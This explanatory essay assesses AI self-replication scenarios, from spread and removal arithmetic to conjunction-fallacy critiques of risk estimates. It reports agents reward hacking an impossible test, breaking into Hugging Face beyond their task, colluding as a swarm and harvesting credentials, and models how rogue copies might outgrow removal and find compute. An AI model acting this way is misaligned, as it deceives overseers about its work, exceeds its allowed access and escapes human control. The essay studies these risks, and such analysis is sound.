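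The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. This was an oversight. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Agents that were stuck looked for another way to pass the test. They soon worked out how to generate the hidden strings, but they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the strings. The agents worked together to learn how the scorer worked, and they thought Hugging Face might have clues.

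METR examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many had several reasons, but the scorer was the main one for around 60. These counts are rough because an AI model classified the reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The agents also wrongly expected the scorer to make a check that OpenAI's version did not make, and they could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

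This was not self-replication, because OpenAI had started the agents and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to find information, not to run copies of their model there. The incident matters to the scenario because it shows how little it takes to produce harmful behavior. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but they did so because it stood in the way of their passing a test.

Many agents wrote that the attack fell outside their task, but this rarely stopped them from joining it. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Nearly all of them ran on the same model, so an inclination found in one was shared by most, as it would be in a population of copies.

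The incident is also evidence about whether agents act to keep themselves running. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, then decided that its chance of passing was close to zero and that sacrificing its run was rational. An agent that valued its own continuation above all would have refused. Agents near the end of their budgets also handed their notes to others with longer to run. The group thus had extra workers and continuity, two of the main benefits of copying, without any agent copying itself.

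### Whether the tests create what they find

A sceptic could argue that all this evidence comes from situations that prompted the behaviour. The Shanghai researchers set a task whose correct answer was to make copies. OpenAI gave its agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, switched off safeguards that its released products have, and let some agents run for days. On this view, the results show what a test can provoke but little about how an agent would behave when used to answer emails.

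Zhang and colleagues reply that crash tests are also simplified but still useful. They add that individual developers often let agents control a cluster directly, without the approval steps that large firms require. They mention one user whose misconfigured agent kept adding copies without limit. Agents in ordinary use also receive goals, deadlines and limited budgets, and some of their tasks are impossible because a file is missing or a password has expired.

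Events before the July incident support this reply. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents were already overstepping their bounds in May, on training tasks unrelated to hacking. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access and could not reach them. It tried to break through the restriction and failed. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was unavailable, and left a note asking other agents to upload it. Nobody had designed these situations to tempt an agent, and similar problems occur every day in offices.

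The objection still applies to any estimate of how often such conduct would occur. Those May tasks were still training runs inside one company, among an enormous number of others. 80,000 Hours reports that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of its attempts at one very hard programming task, but that companies find much lower rates across more typical work. A scenario's author can therefore cite these tests to defend an opening in which an agent oversteps its task, but not to estimate how often agents would do so.

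### Which motive has the best support

A lasting goal has the least support, partly because none of these studies looked for one. Looking for one would mean giving a model many easy, unrelated tasks and checking whether the same unrequested aim appeared in all of them. The closest evidence from the July incident is OpenAI's observation that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details for the group, which they called a "swarm". But that aim grew out of a shared test, and agents picked it up from one another. The Shanghai results also fit poorly with a fixed drive to multiply, since the Claude models showed perfect restraint in one test and made too many copies in the other.

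The evidence that AI systems would copy themselves to avoid shutdown is only slightly stronger. Agents did copy themselves when something was removing them, but they had been told to keep the service running, and the one comparison that isolated the effect of the threat found almost none.

An order from a person is the best supported of the four. Agents have repeatedly copied themselves when told to, so all it takes is somebody willing to tell them. Copying as a means to a task is second, well ahead of the other two. Agents have made copies to finish a job after being told not to use the resources involved, and newer agents have broken into another company's systems for a test score. No agent in the Shanghai tests or the July incident copied itself onto a machine it had no right to use in order to finish unrelated work. Still, a scenario that opens with a forgotten agent stuck on an impossible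 job is better supported than one that opens with an AI determined to survive.

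## Whether the copies would survive, spread and do harm

In step 5 of the scenario, copies appear faster than people remove them, and in step 6 they do serious harm. Researchers have tested these two steps least. The Toronto worm ran for a week on a closed network where nobody tried to remove it, and no responsible group would release copies on the open internet to test them. Any estimate therefore has to rely on indirect evidence, mostly from ordinary malware and the cost of computing power.

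### When a population grows

Suppose each copy sets up an average of b new copies a day and faces a removal rate of d a day, from defenders deleting it or somebody unplugging the machine. A population that starts with N₀ copies has N₀e^((b−d)t) copies after t days. If b is larger than d, the population doubles about every 0.69/(b−d) days. If d is larger, it halves about every 0.69/(d−b) days. On average, a copy lasts 1/d days and sets up b/d new copies in that time.

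Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have a doubling time of days, which is very slow for a worm. Its network could still keep growing if compromised devices infected enough others, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

The clean-up of Mirai gives a rough idea of d, the removal rate. Mirai was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control, and it spread in 2016 by trying default passwords on poorly secured devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, Anthropic cites a clean-up in which 92 per cent of infections disappeared within 14 days when internet providers quarantined the affected customers, compared with 74 per cent when customers received no notification. If d is constant, the share of infections left after 14 days is e^(−14d), so d is about 0.18 a day with quarantine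 and 0.10 without notification.

Now take a population that would double every five days if nobody removed any copies, so that b is 0.139 a day.

| | Quarantine | No notification |
|---|---|---|
| Infections gone after 14 days | 92% | 74% |
| Removal rate (d) | 0.18 a day | 0.10 a day |
| What happens to the population | Halves every 17 days | Doubles every 16 days |
| 1,000 copies after 60 days | About 80 | About 12,700 |

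The same copies die out under one policy and multiply under the other. This comparison is an illustration, not a prediction about AI systems. It ignores reinfection, which is likely when a cleaned device keeps its default password. It also ignores adaptation, though an agent might change its methods when its copies start to vanish, and it assumes that every provider acts and that new targets never run out. Mirai was unusually easy to remove because it stayed in a device's working memory, which a restart cleared. A copy with gigabytes of weights in storage could be set to start again after a restart.

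The break-even points are more informative than the example. A population must double in less than 3.8 days to outgrow the quarantine, and in less than 7.2 days to outgrow the clean-up without notification. Anthropic estimates that its larger television-box model would need 71 to 150 hours to prepare an installation, which implies a doubling time of 3.0 to 6.3 days at best. At that rate, its copies would outgrow the slower clean-up but might not outgrow the quarantine. The smaller model would need 28 to 51 hours, fast enough to outgrow both. But these times leave out finding a target, breaking in and recovering from failed attempts, and neither model could complete the whole sequence in Anthropic's tests.

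A population can also persist when d is larger than b if somebody keeps releasing new copies, even if defenders eventually end every individual outbreak. With s new copies a day, the population settles at about s/(d−b). In the quarantine example, ten new copies a day would sustain a population of about 240.

### Palisade's spread simulator

Palisade Research built a public simulator that, according to The Decoder, models a world in which agents hack and spread as effectively as they did in the laboratory. Live in the Future reports that, under ideal conditions in the simulator, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. Palisade calls this an upper bound, not a realistic forecast.

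Simple arithmetic gives the same number. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes and 81 per cent of attempts succeed, the population multiplies by 1.81 each round. Twelve hours allow 16 rounds, and 1.81 to the power of 16 is about 13,000. If the simulator works roughly this way, it makes three important assumptions.

The first assumption is that nobody removes a copy, so d is zero. This is fairly reasonable over 12 hours, since many companies take days to notice an intrusion.

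Second, the projection assumes that there is always another vulnerable machine with suitable hardware. At the same pace, 24 hours would produce about 169 million copies. Each copy of the 122-billion-weight Qwen model needs two large GPUs, so the copies would need about 340 million GPUs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had computing power equal to fewer than 4 million H100s, a common data-centre GPU, at the end of 2025. Growth would have to slow long before the second day ended, because the copies would run out of suitable machines.

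The third assumption, that copies are as capable as the original, affects the result most. One agent attacking one server at a time could make only about 16 copies in 12 hours, so other copies would have to make nearly all of the 13,000. But in Palisade's experiment, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen, and Qwen succeeded in only 19 per cent of its own attempts. At that rate, 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies. Even Qwen3.6-27B, at 33 per cent, would produce only about 100. Reaching 13,000 would therefore require a population of agents as capable as Opus 4.6, each able to install an equally capable copy, and no experiment has produced such a population.

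### Where the computing power would come from

Security specialists disagree about whether uncontrolled agents could find enough hardware. Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic warns of AI models spreading across internet* (2026) reports that sceptics expect models to be too big to move efficiently and to lack the computing power to operate independently. Agents could get hardware by hijacking household devices, breaking into data-centre machines or renting servers.

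#### Household devices

Household devices are plentiful, but each has very little computing power. Kimwolf, a recent botnet of mainly Android television boxes, infected more than two million devices. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of a 26-billion-weight model, with 15 boxes sharing each copy. Together the boxes would have about as much computing power as 40 H100s, which Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* gives as a maximum.

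The numbers are consistent. Two million television boxes in groups of 15 make about 133,000 groups, and at the measured 0.39 tokens a second per group, the fleet would produce 52,000 tokens a second. Five ordinary servers with eight H100s each would match that if each H100 produced 1,300 tokens a second, which is a believable speed for a model of this kind. One H100 therefore produces as much as about 50,000 television boxes.

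Even this may be too optimistic, because the 15 boxes in the experiment shared a local network, while hijacked boxes would be in different homes and would exchange data more slowly. Boxes would also drop out before the work was done. At the slower of the two Mirai removal rates, a group of 15 would lose its first member after about 17 hours on average, but preparing a new installation takes at least 71 hours. Each group would need spare boxes and a way to replace missing ones automatically.

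Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agent time, even at 28 hours per device. But the copies would share that work as they multiplied. One copy could become two million in 21 doublings, which would take less than a month at 28 hours each if nothing failed and nobody removed a copy. The copies' slowness is a more serious obstacle to what they could do after spreading. Each would write about 34,000 tokens a day, so a task that takes a data-centre model minutes could take a copy a week.

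A replicator could get around some of these limits by using ordinary code for routine work and consulting a model only when something unexpected happens. Most devices would then not need a model. The Toronto worm had a similar design, and its makers argue on CleverHans, a research blog, that this exposes any networked device to attack.

#### Stolen and rented GPUs

Data-centre GPUs would solve the speed problem. The Toronto researchers note that an attacker who uses victims' hardware pays nothing for each additional machine. But these GPUs are expensive, so their owners have reason to notice when one slows down. Anthropic did not test spreading through commercial data centres, as The Korea Times notes, and Palisade supplied its own GPU servers, so nobody has measured how many of these machines an agent could find and keep.

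Agents that rent computers don't have to break into them, but they need an income. At $1 to $2 an hour, one copy of Qwen3.6-27B costs $24 to $48 a day, and 1,000 copies cost roughly $9 million to $18 million a year. Each copy has to cover its own rent before it can pay for another. In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR considered fraud as a source of income and found no decisive barrier to a large population. American victims reported losing about $2.9 billion in 2023 to business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. One per cent of that would pay for roughly 1,700 to 3,300 copies for a year. The agents would have to compete with experienced criminals for the money, move it without losing their accounts and find companies willing to rent to them.

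Who is right depends on how many copies are enough and how capable they must be. Theft or fraud could probably secure the computing power for a few hundred copies of a small model, so the sceptics' argument is weak against a population of that size. It is much stronger against a large population of the best models, because a closed model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, would need at least 125 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one copy. At present, an uncontrolled population could be large or highly capable, but it would have great difficulty being both.

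More efficient models would ease this limit, but waiting for them would not necessarily help the copies relative to everyone else, because companies and governments could run the same models on far more hardware.

### What could remove the copies

Operators usually control conventional botnets through a few command servers, so police can disable a whole network by seizing those servers. A replicator that carries its own model may have none. Zhou and Freeman emphasise that it would have no central point to shut off, and Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, raises the same concern in the Cyprus Mail. Without such a point, the quickest remedy is unavailable, but copies could still be removed gradually, as when providers cleaned up the Mirai botnet one customer at a time.

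The best means of removal depends on where the copies run:

- Internet providers can isolate infected homes, which the heavy traffic of a split model would help them to spot.
- Cloud companies can switch off a rented server once they identify it. They would also do so for an unpaid bill, without knowing that an AI agent was the customer.
- Companies that sell access to a model can cut off agents that rent it.
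- Organisations can wipe their own hacked machines, but first they have to notice the intrusion. A neglected server with no one responsible for it is the hardest case.

Other measures reduce b instead of raising d. Fixing flaws and banning default passwords leave an agent with fewer machines to enter. Britain has banned default passwords by law, according to iXBT's *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), though such a law does little about insecure devices already in people's homes. The Toronto worm used newly published advisories, so announcing a flaw can help the attacker until owners install the fix. Public websites that host models could block downloads of the weights a worm uses, which would hinder copies that fetch their weights from the web but not those that pass them directly from machine to machine.

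The rates at which copies are made and lost are linked. An agent that scans more machines and moves more files will probably make copies faster, but it will also be easier to detect. If it works slowly to stay hidden, it may not make enough copies to replace those it loses. This trade-off is one reason to doubt any scenario in which the copies spread explosively and remain unnoticed for months.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents to counter hostile ones. These agents could search for copies as quickly as the copies searched for targets, but they might damage the machines they entered. If they could spread without permission, they would be another uncontrolled population.

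*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 paper from the think tank RAND, examined several drastic responses to a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. These included deploying specialised AI defenders, shutting down the internet globally, and setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse would destroy electronics. The paper found serious problems with all of them. The last two would do immense damage themselves and could still miss some copies. Using either against copies on television boxes would do far more harm than the copies. They make sense only if the copies already threaten a catastrophe and every ordinary measure has failed, which a scenario's author would need to establish separately.

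The closest thing to a real test of removing AI agents came in the summer of 2026. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, describe several groups of OpenAI agents that formed, were wiped out and started again. This was an easy case for the defenders, since the agents ran mostly on computers that OpenAI owned and could clear. New groups still kept appearing, which supports the point about repeated releases, that removing a population leaves in place the conditions that produced it.

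### From a persistent population to a catastrophe

Malware can survive for years without causing a disaster. The Conficker worm of 2008 was still on hundreds of thousands of computers a decade later. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the Kimwolf botnet was so large that it briefly overtook Google in a ranking of the most popular websites. Most people have still never heard of it. A scenario that ends in catastrophe therefore has to explain what AI copies would do that earlier malware did not, and it has more to explain if the harm is greater.

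| Harm | What it requires beyond persistence | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen computing power and slower machines | Nothing | The Morris worm, 1988 |
| Cancelled operations or closed businesses for days | Damage to machines that essential services depend on | WannaCry, 2017 |
| Losses of hundreds of billions of dollars | Disruption across many industries that outpaces repairs | None on that scale; estimates for the NotPetya malware of 2017 are around $10 billion |
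| Mass deaths or a permanent loss of human control | Power over weapons, disease or vital infrastructure, and the ability to withstand a determined response | None |

Serious disruption doesn't require great intelligence or much computing power. A botnet of two million devices can flood websites with traffic whether or not it runs a model, because the damage comes from the devices' internet connections. The first two rows of the table are therefore plausible outcomes of a successful release. Experts who spoke to Live Science worry more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about AI acting on its own, and criminals would have an obvious reason to aim for the outcome in the second row.

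Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a much larger claim in September 2026, when he warned that within a year AI might be able to hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. According to iXBT, he puts the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's calculation for television boxes does not support a claim that large, since it arrives at the equivalent of 40 GPUs, about one hundred-thousandth of Epoch AI's upper estimate for three leading companies. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis.

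The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company describing a more realistic worst case, a swarm that does not rely on television boxes alone. Different models would run on different kinds of hardware and copy themselves in different ways. The swarm could persist on household devices and use data-centre machines for computation. This answers Martin's objection if the swarm can take and hold data-centre GPUs, but nobody has tested whether it can.

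Besides having hardware, the copies must pursue compatible aims. The July incident at OpenAI supports this premise, because hundreds of agents running mostly on one model cooperated without being told to. But they were all trying to pass the same test. Copies that inherit a spreadsheet task from a forgotten company would have no reason to attack a power station, and a swarm running on different models would have less in common than agents sharing one model. A scenario with mass deaths needs an operator who wants them, a goal that leads the agents to cause them, or an enormous accident.

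The copies also need a source of power that others lack. If they run an open-weight model, governments, companies and criminals can run it too. Defenders would generally have better models and far more hardware. The copies could overcome that disadvantage by attacking where defences were weakest, as worms do now, but this makes a damaging outbreak more plausible than lasting control over the world's institutions.

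If people failed to remove a small population of copies, it might be more dangerous a year later, because it could download better models as developers released them and learn from notes that earlier copies left. Anthropic calls slow replicators a "bellwether" for faster ones that could breach better-protected machines. But slow replication would also give defenders months to fix devices and trace copies, if they recognised what was happening.

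To cause the worst outcomes, the copies would also have to survive the damage they caused. They run on electricity, cooling and spare parts that people supply, and an attack that brought down power grids would switch off many of their own machines. RAND's study of extinction scenarios counts the ability to operate without human maintenance among the capabilities an AI would need. If a scenario has copies on rented servers and other people's televisions overthrow society, its author must explain how they stop depending on that society.

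## Why detail makes a scenario more convincing and less likely

Details about where the copies find their GPUs, or how they keep running after the power fails, make a self-replication scenario easier to believe. They also make it less likely to come true as written, because each detail is one more thing that has to happen. In experiments, doctors and professional forecasters have overlooked this, much as students do.

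### What each detail costs

The conjunction rule of probability is that two events together can never be more probable than either one alone. In one invented story, a trading firm forgets an agent in March 2027 and the agent's copies overload a hospital group's systems in June. Every future that fits this story is one in which agents overload a hospital group's systems that June, but agents from a criminal gang or a university laboratory could also do this. The story with the trading firm is therefore less probable than the overload by itself, unless the agents could have come from nowhere else.

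For a sequence of steps, the chain rule gives the exact figure. If A₁ to Aₙ are the steps and the vertical bar means "given", then

P(all n steps) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × P(A₃ | A₁, A₂) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

Suppose a scenario has eight details, each 80 per cent likely given the earlier ones. The whole scenario has about a 17 per cent chance of coming true (0.8⁸), although each detail seems likely. With 16 such details, the chance is under 3 per cent.

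These figures apply to the whole story, not to its ending alone. Agents could disrupt a hospital in thousands of distinct ways, including the one in the trading-firm story, and the probability that they disrupt it is the sum of the probabilities of all those ways. So a reader can be nearly certain that a scenario is wrong in its details and still think its ending is likely.

### Experiments with students, doctors and forecasters

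In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested whether people follow the conjunction rule. In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. They then chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, but 85 per cent chose it. Linda sounds like a feminist, and the students seem to have judged how well each statement fitted her instead of how likely it was.

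Expert knowledge did not help. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors descriptions of patients and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. In direct comparisons, an average of 91 per cent ranked the combination of an unusual symptom, such as partial paralysis, and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone. The researchers asked 62 of the doctors whether they had read "partial paralysis" as "partial paralysis and nothing else", which would have made their ranking reasonable, and 60 said they had not.

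The test closest to AI scenarios took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Its 115 subjects were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

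In a similar test, 245 students estimated the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people. They put the chance of such a flood somewhere in North America at 2.2 per cent, and the chance of one caused by an earthquake in California at 3.1 per cent.

In both cases, the extra detail supplied a cause. Another experiment suggests that the causal link matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question was instead about one man having had a heart attack and an unrelated man being over 55, 29 per cent made the same error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher figure then raises their estimate of the two occurring together.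 A reader who accepts that 10,000 rogue copies could overload a hospital may likewise become too confident in the whole story that produces the 10,000 copies.

The experiments don't show how often people make this mistake in ordinary life, because the researchers designed the problems to provoke it. Each forecaster in Istanbul also saw only one version of the question, so none of them gave two contradictory answers. But readers of a published scenario are in the same position, since they see the detailed story and nobody asks them how likely the outcome is on its own.

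People make this error much less often when asked for counts instead of percentages. When the heart-attack problem asked for percentages, 65 per cent of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had one at any age. When it asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent made the error, and only 11 per cent did when students also estimated how many of the men were over 55. Readers of the hospital story could ask themselves how many of 1,000 possible futures include an attack like the one in the story, and how many of those begin with an oversight at a trading firm.

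### Imagining an outcome

People also become more confident that a possibility is true after they explain or imagine it. The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed experiments showing this in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). Koehler suggests that people temporarily assume the possibility is true and check how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they see the problem in terms of that possibility, look for evidence that bears on it, and neglect the alternatives.

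If Koehler is right, a scenario's author is more exposed to this effect than its readers, because the author spends weeks or months treating the story as true. The added confidence can be justified, since working through a story can reveal a real mechanism that nobody had noticed, but the author's confidence would rise even without such a discovery.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a more general account, in which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", although the phrases mean the same thing. Psychologists call naming the components "unpacking", and it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or underrated.

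In one of the experiments, people took the last digit of their telephone number and estimated the percentage of American couples with that many children. The average estimates for the ten digits added up to 199 per cent. A random digit gave people little reason to think the answer was high, so focusing on one possibility seems to have been enough to raise their estimates. But unpacking can also lower an estimate, as it did in later experiments that named untypical examples.

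Unpacking the phrase "uncontrolled AI system" into a list of criminals, hostile states and forgotten agents will probably make such a system seem more likely. That could correct an oversight or inflate a sound estimate, and writers on AI risk can't tell which from the change alone. Estimating the probability of every possible outcome helps, because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock ran such a check on experts. According to the economics site Econlib (2006), which draws on Tetlock's book, the experts worked through many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Their probabilities added up to about 100 per cent beforehand, but the total for Canada averaged 158 per cent afterwards. The experts had also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so the exercise made them less accurate. Tetlock found the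 largest effect among "foxes", his term for open-minded experts, when they specialised in the country concerned. "Hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory, avoided the mistake because they dismissed the odder scenarios.

The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the total of 158 per cent, because it comes from only two topics and different events could have reversed it. Quebec's voters, for example, rejected sovereignty in 1995 by only about one percentage point. The total is wrong whatever happens, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would correct the total, and an estimate of 30 per cent would become 19. This is only a rough fix, since the experts probably inflated the most vivid outcomes more than the others.

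### Marcus on AI 2027

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus applies the conjunction argument to AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, displace humanity. He compares its appeal to that of the Linda problem and calls it "a house of improbable longshots". He supposes that the scenario needs eight things to happen and gives each a 5 per cent chance, which he considers generous. If the eight are independent, the chance that all of them happen is 0.05⁸, or about one in 26 billion.

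Marcus is right that the story was never likely to come true exactly as written. But his figure of one in 26 billion depends almost entirely on the assumption, made for simplicity, that the events are independent. If eight events with a 5 per cent chance each were so closely linked that either all happened or none did, the chance of all eight would be 5 per cent, more than a billion times higher than his figure. Some of the events in AI 2027 clearly are linked. For instance, an AI system that is excellent at AI research would make the later technical advances more likely.

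The calculation is also little help in judging what happens if events run late. Marcus observes that one delayed step pushes back everything after it. That is a good reason to doubt the dates, but a catastrophe in 2035 would still matter, and he concedes that he can't rule out human-level AI within ten years. His better objection, which doesn't depend on multiplying probabilities, is that AI 2027 introduces a series of ever more capable systems and never explains how anyone builds them. A reader who agrees should lower the estimate for those particular steps.

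### Many routes to one outcome

An outcome can be much more likely than any single scenario that leads to it. If there are ten independent scenarios, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance that none of them happens is 0.97¹⁰, or 74 per cent, so the chance of the outcome is 26 per cent. A critic who considered the scenarios one at a time could correctly dismiss each as improbable and still miss that risk.

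Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make people more likely to make this mistake. People who judge by scenarios tend to think an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps is more probable than one that can happen in many unlikely ways, even when the two are equally probable. A vivid story can therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance of its particular route and underestimate the chance of reaching its ending by any route.

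Adding up routes can also mislead. If the ten routes all depend on one condition, they may succeed or fail together, and the total could be as low as 3 per cent. Self-replication scenarios have this problem because, however they begin, the copies must multiply faster than people remove them. Suppose, for illustration, that a replicator could get loose in five independent ways, each with a 20 per cent chance. The chance that at least one happens is 67 per cent. If there is a 10 per cent chance that defences are too weak to contain whatever gets loose, the chance of a growing population is about 7 per cent, and no number of extra routes can raise it above 10. Listing more ways for an outbreak to start may therefore add very little to the estimated risk.

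### Steps that share a cause

Steps in a chain can depend on one another because they have a common cause. Suppose that highly capable agents have a 50 per cent chance of existing by some date. A scenario has five steps, each 95 per cent likely if such agents exist and 40 per cent likely if they do not. The chance of all five is

0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ = 0.39.

Someone who estimates each of the five steps separately will give each a probability of 67.5 per cent, the average of 95 and 40 per cent. Multiplying the five estimates gives 14 per cent, little more than a third of the right answer.

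The chain rule still holds, but using 67.5 per cent for every step is a mistake, because each success is evidence that highly capable agents exist, which makes the next step more likely.

| Step | Chance that capable agents exist, given the earlier steps | Chance of this step, given the earlier steps | Chance of all steps so far | Same, using 67.5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
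| 2 | 70% | 79% | 53% | 46% |
| 3 | 85% | 87% | 46% | 31% |
| 4 | 93% | 91% | 42% | 21% |
| 5 | 97% | 93% | 39% | 14% |

By the fifth step, almost no doubt remains about whether capable agents exist, so an estimator who keeps using 67.5 per cent for every step counts the same doubt five times.

Dependence between events can also lower their combined probability. Suppose a noisy first outbreak has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and a second, more harmful one also has a 50 per cent chance when considered alone. Multiplying these gives a 25 per cent chance of both. But if the first outbreak leads companies to fix their servers, and this cuts the chance of the second to 20 per cent, the chance of both is 10 per cent.

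### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a careful example of the method. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith divides the argument into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running total |
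|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, make plans, and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
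| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion in all | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

These premises are much broader than the details of a story. The fourth covers any deployed systems, in any country, at any time before 2070, so it lowers the overall probability far less than a claim about one company in one month would. Carlsmith also points out that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, so the 5 per cent does not cover the whole risk.

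Carlsmith calls the estimate highly unstable and warns about the dangers of multi-step arguments. In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10 per cent. Modest changes to several premises can produce a change of that size. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about 15 per cent of its value, so that 40 per cent becomes 46, doubles the result.

### The charge that long chains give low answers

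Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, calls the misuse of this method the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people estimate each stage without assuming that the earlier ones have happened, or assume it but don't adjust their estimates enough. He says they also forget alternative routes. And because they avoid extreme probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by listing more stages. The software engineer Jeff Kaufman quotes and replies to this criticism in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016).

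Yudkowsky's example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 forecast of whether Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to survive, and a 50 per cent chance at each gives about 2 per cent overall. Trump won, and although one surprise can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, Yudkowsky criticises the reasoning behind it. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first appeared, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than first estimated.

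Reluctance to use extreme numbers can by itself make an estimate far too low. Suppose the right probability for a claim is 90 per cent and somebody divides it into 24 equally likely steps. Each step would need a conditional probability of 99.6 per cent. Few people would feel entitled to give a number that high, but giving each step 95 per cent makes the overall probability only 29 per cent.

Yudkowsky also used Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work as an example. Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities, saw no significant alternative route, and had wanted the answer to be high. He agrees that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But he defends the method because splitting a large question into parts makes people think through steps they would otherwise skip. He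 notes that businesses successfully predict sales by multiplying the share of customers who continue from each stage to the next.

That comparison supports the arithmetic more than it supports its use on AI catastrophes. A business can measure its conditional probabilities by counting how many customers reached the fourth stage and how many of them went on to the fifth. The probabilities for an AI catastrophe have to be estimated without such counts, because nobody has a record of cases in which AI systems sought power and people did or did not stop them.

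Nate Soares, a long-standing colleague of Yudkowsky, applies the criticism to Carlsmith. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praises the report but calls its estimate of 5 per cent "much too low" and puts his own above 77 per cent. He argues that survival could be divided into steps too, since it may also require many things to go right. If survival requires six things, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the probability of survival is about 26 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is about 74 per cent.

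Soares has a point about the choice of steps, but the multiple-stage fallacy explains only part of this disagreement. If the last of Carlsmith's six premises stays at 95 per cent, the other five would have to average about 96 per cent to give a total of 77 per cent. Carlsmith gave two of them 40 per cent. Raising those two to 96 per cent requires a different view of how hard it is to build AI systems that don't seek power and how well people would respond if some did, not just less timidity about extreme numbers.

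### When to multiply

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is sound if the outcome requires every step and each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Palisade's experiment with successive copies met both conditions, because each generation needed the one before it and the researchers measured later success rates on copies that earlier runs had produced.

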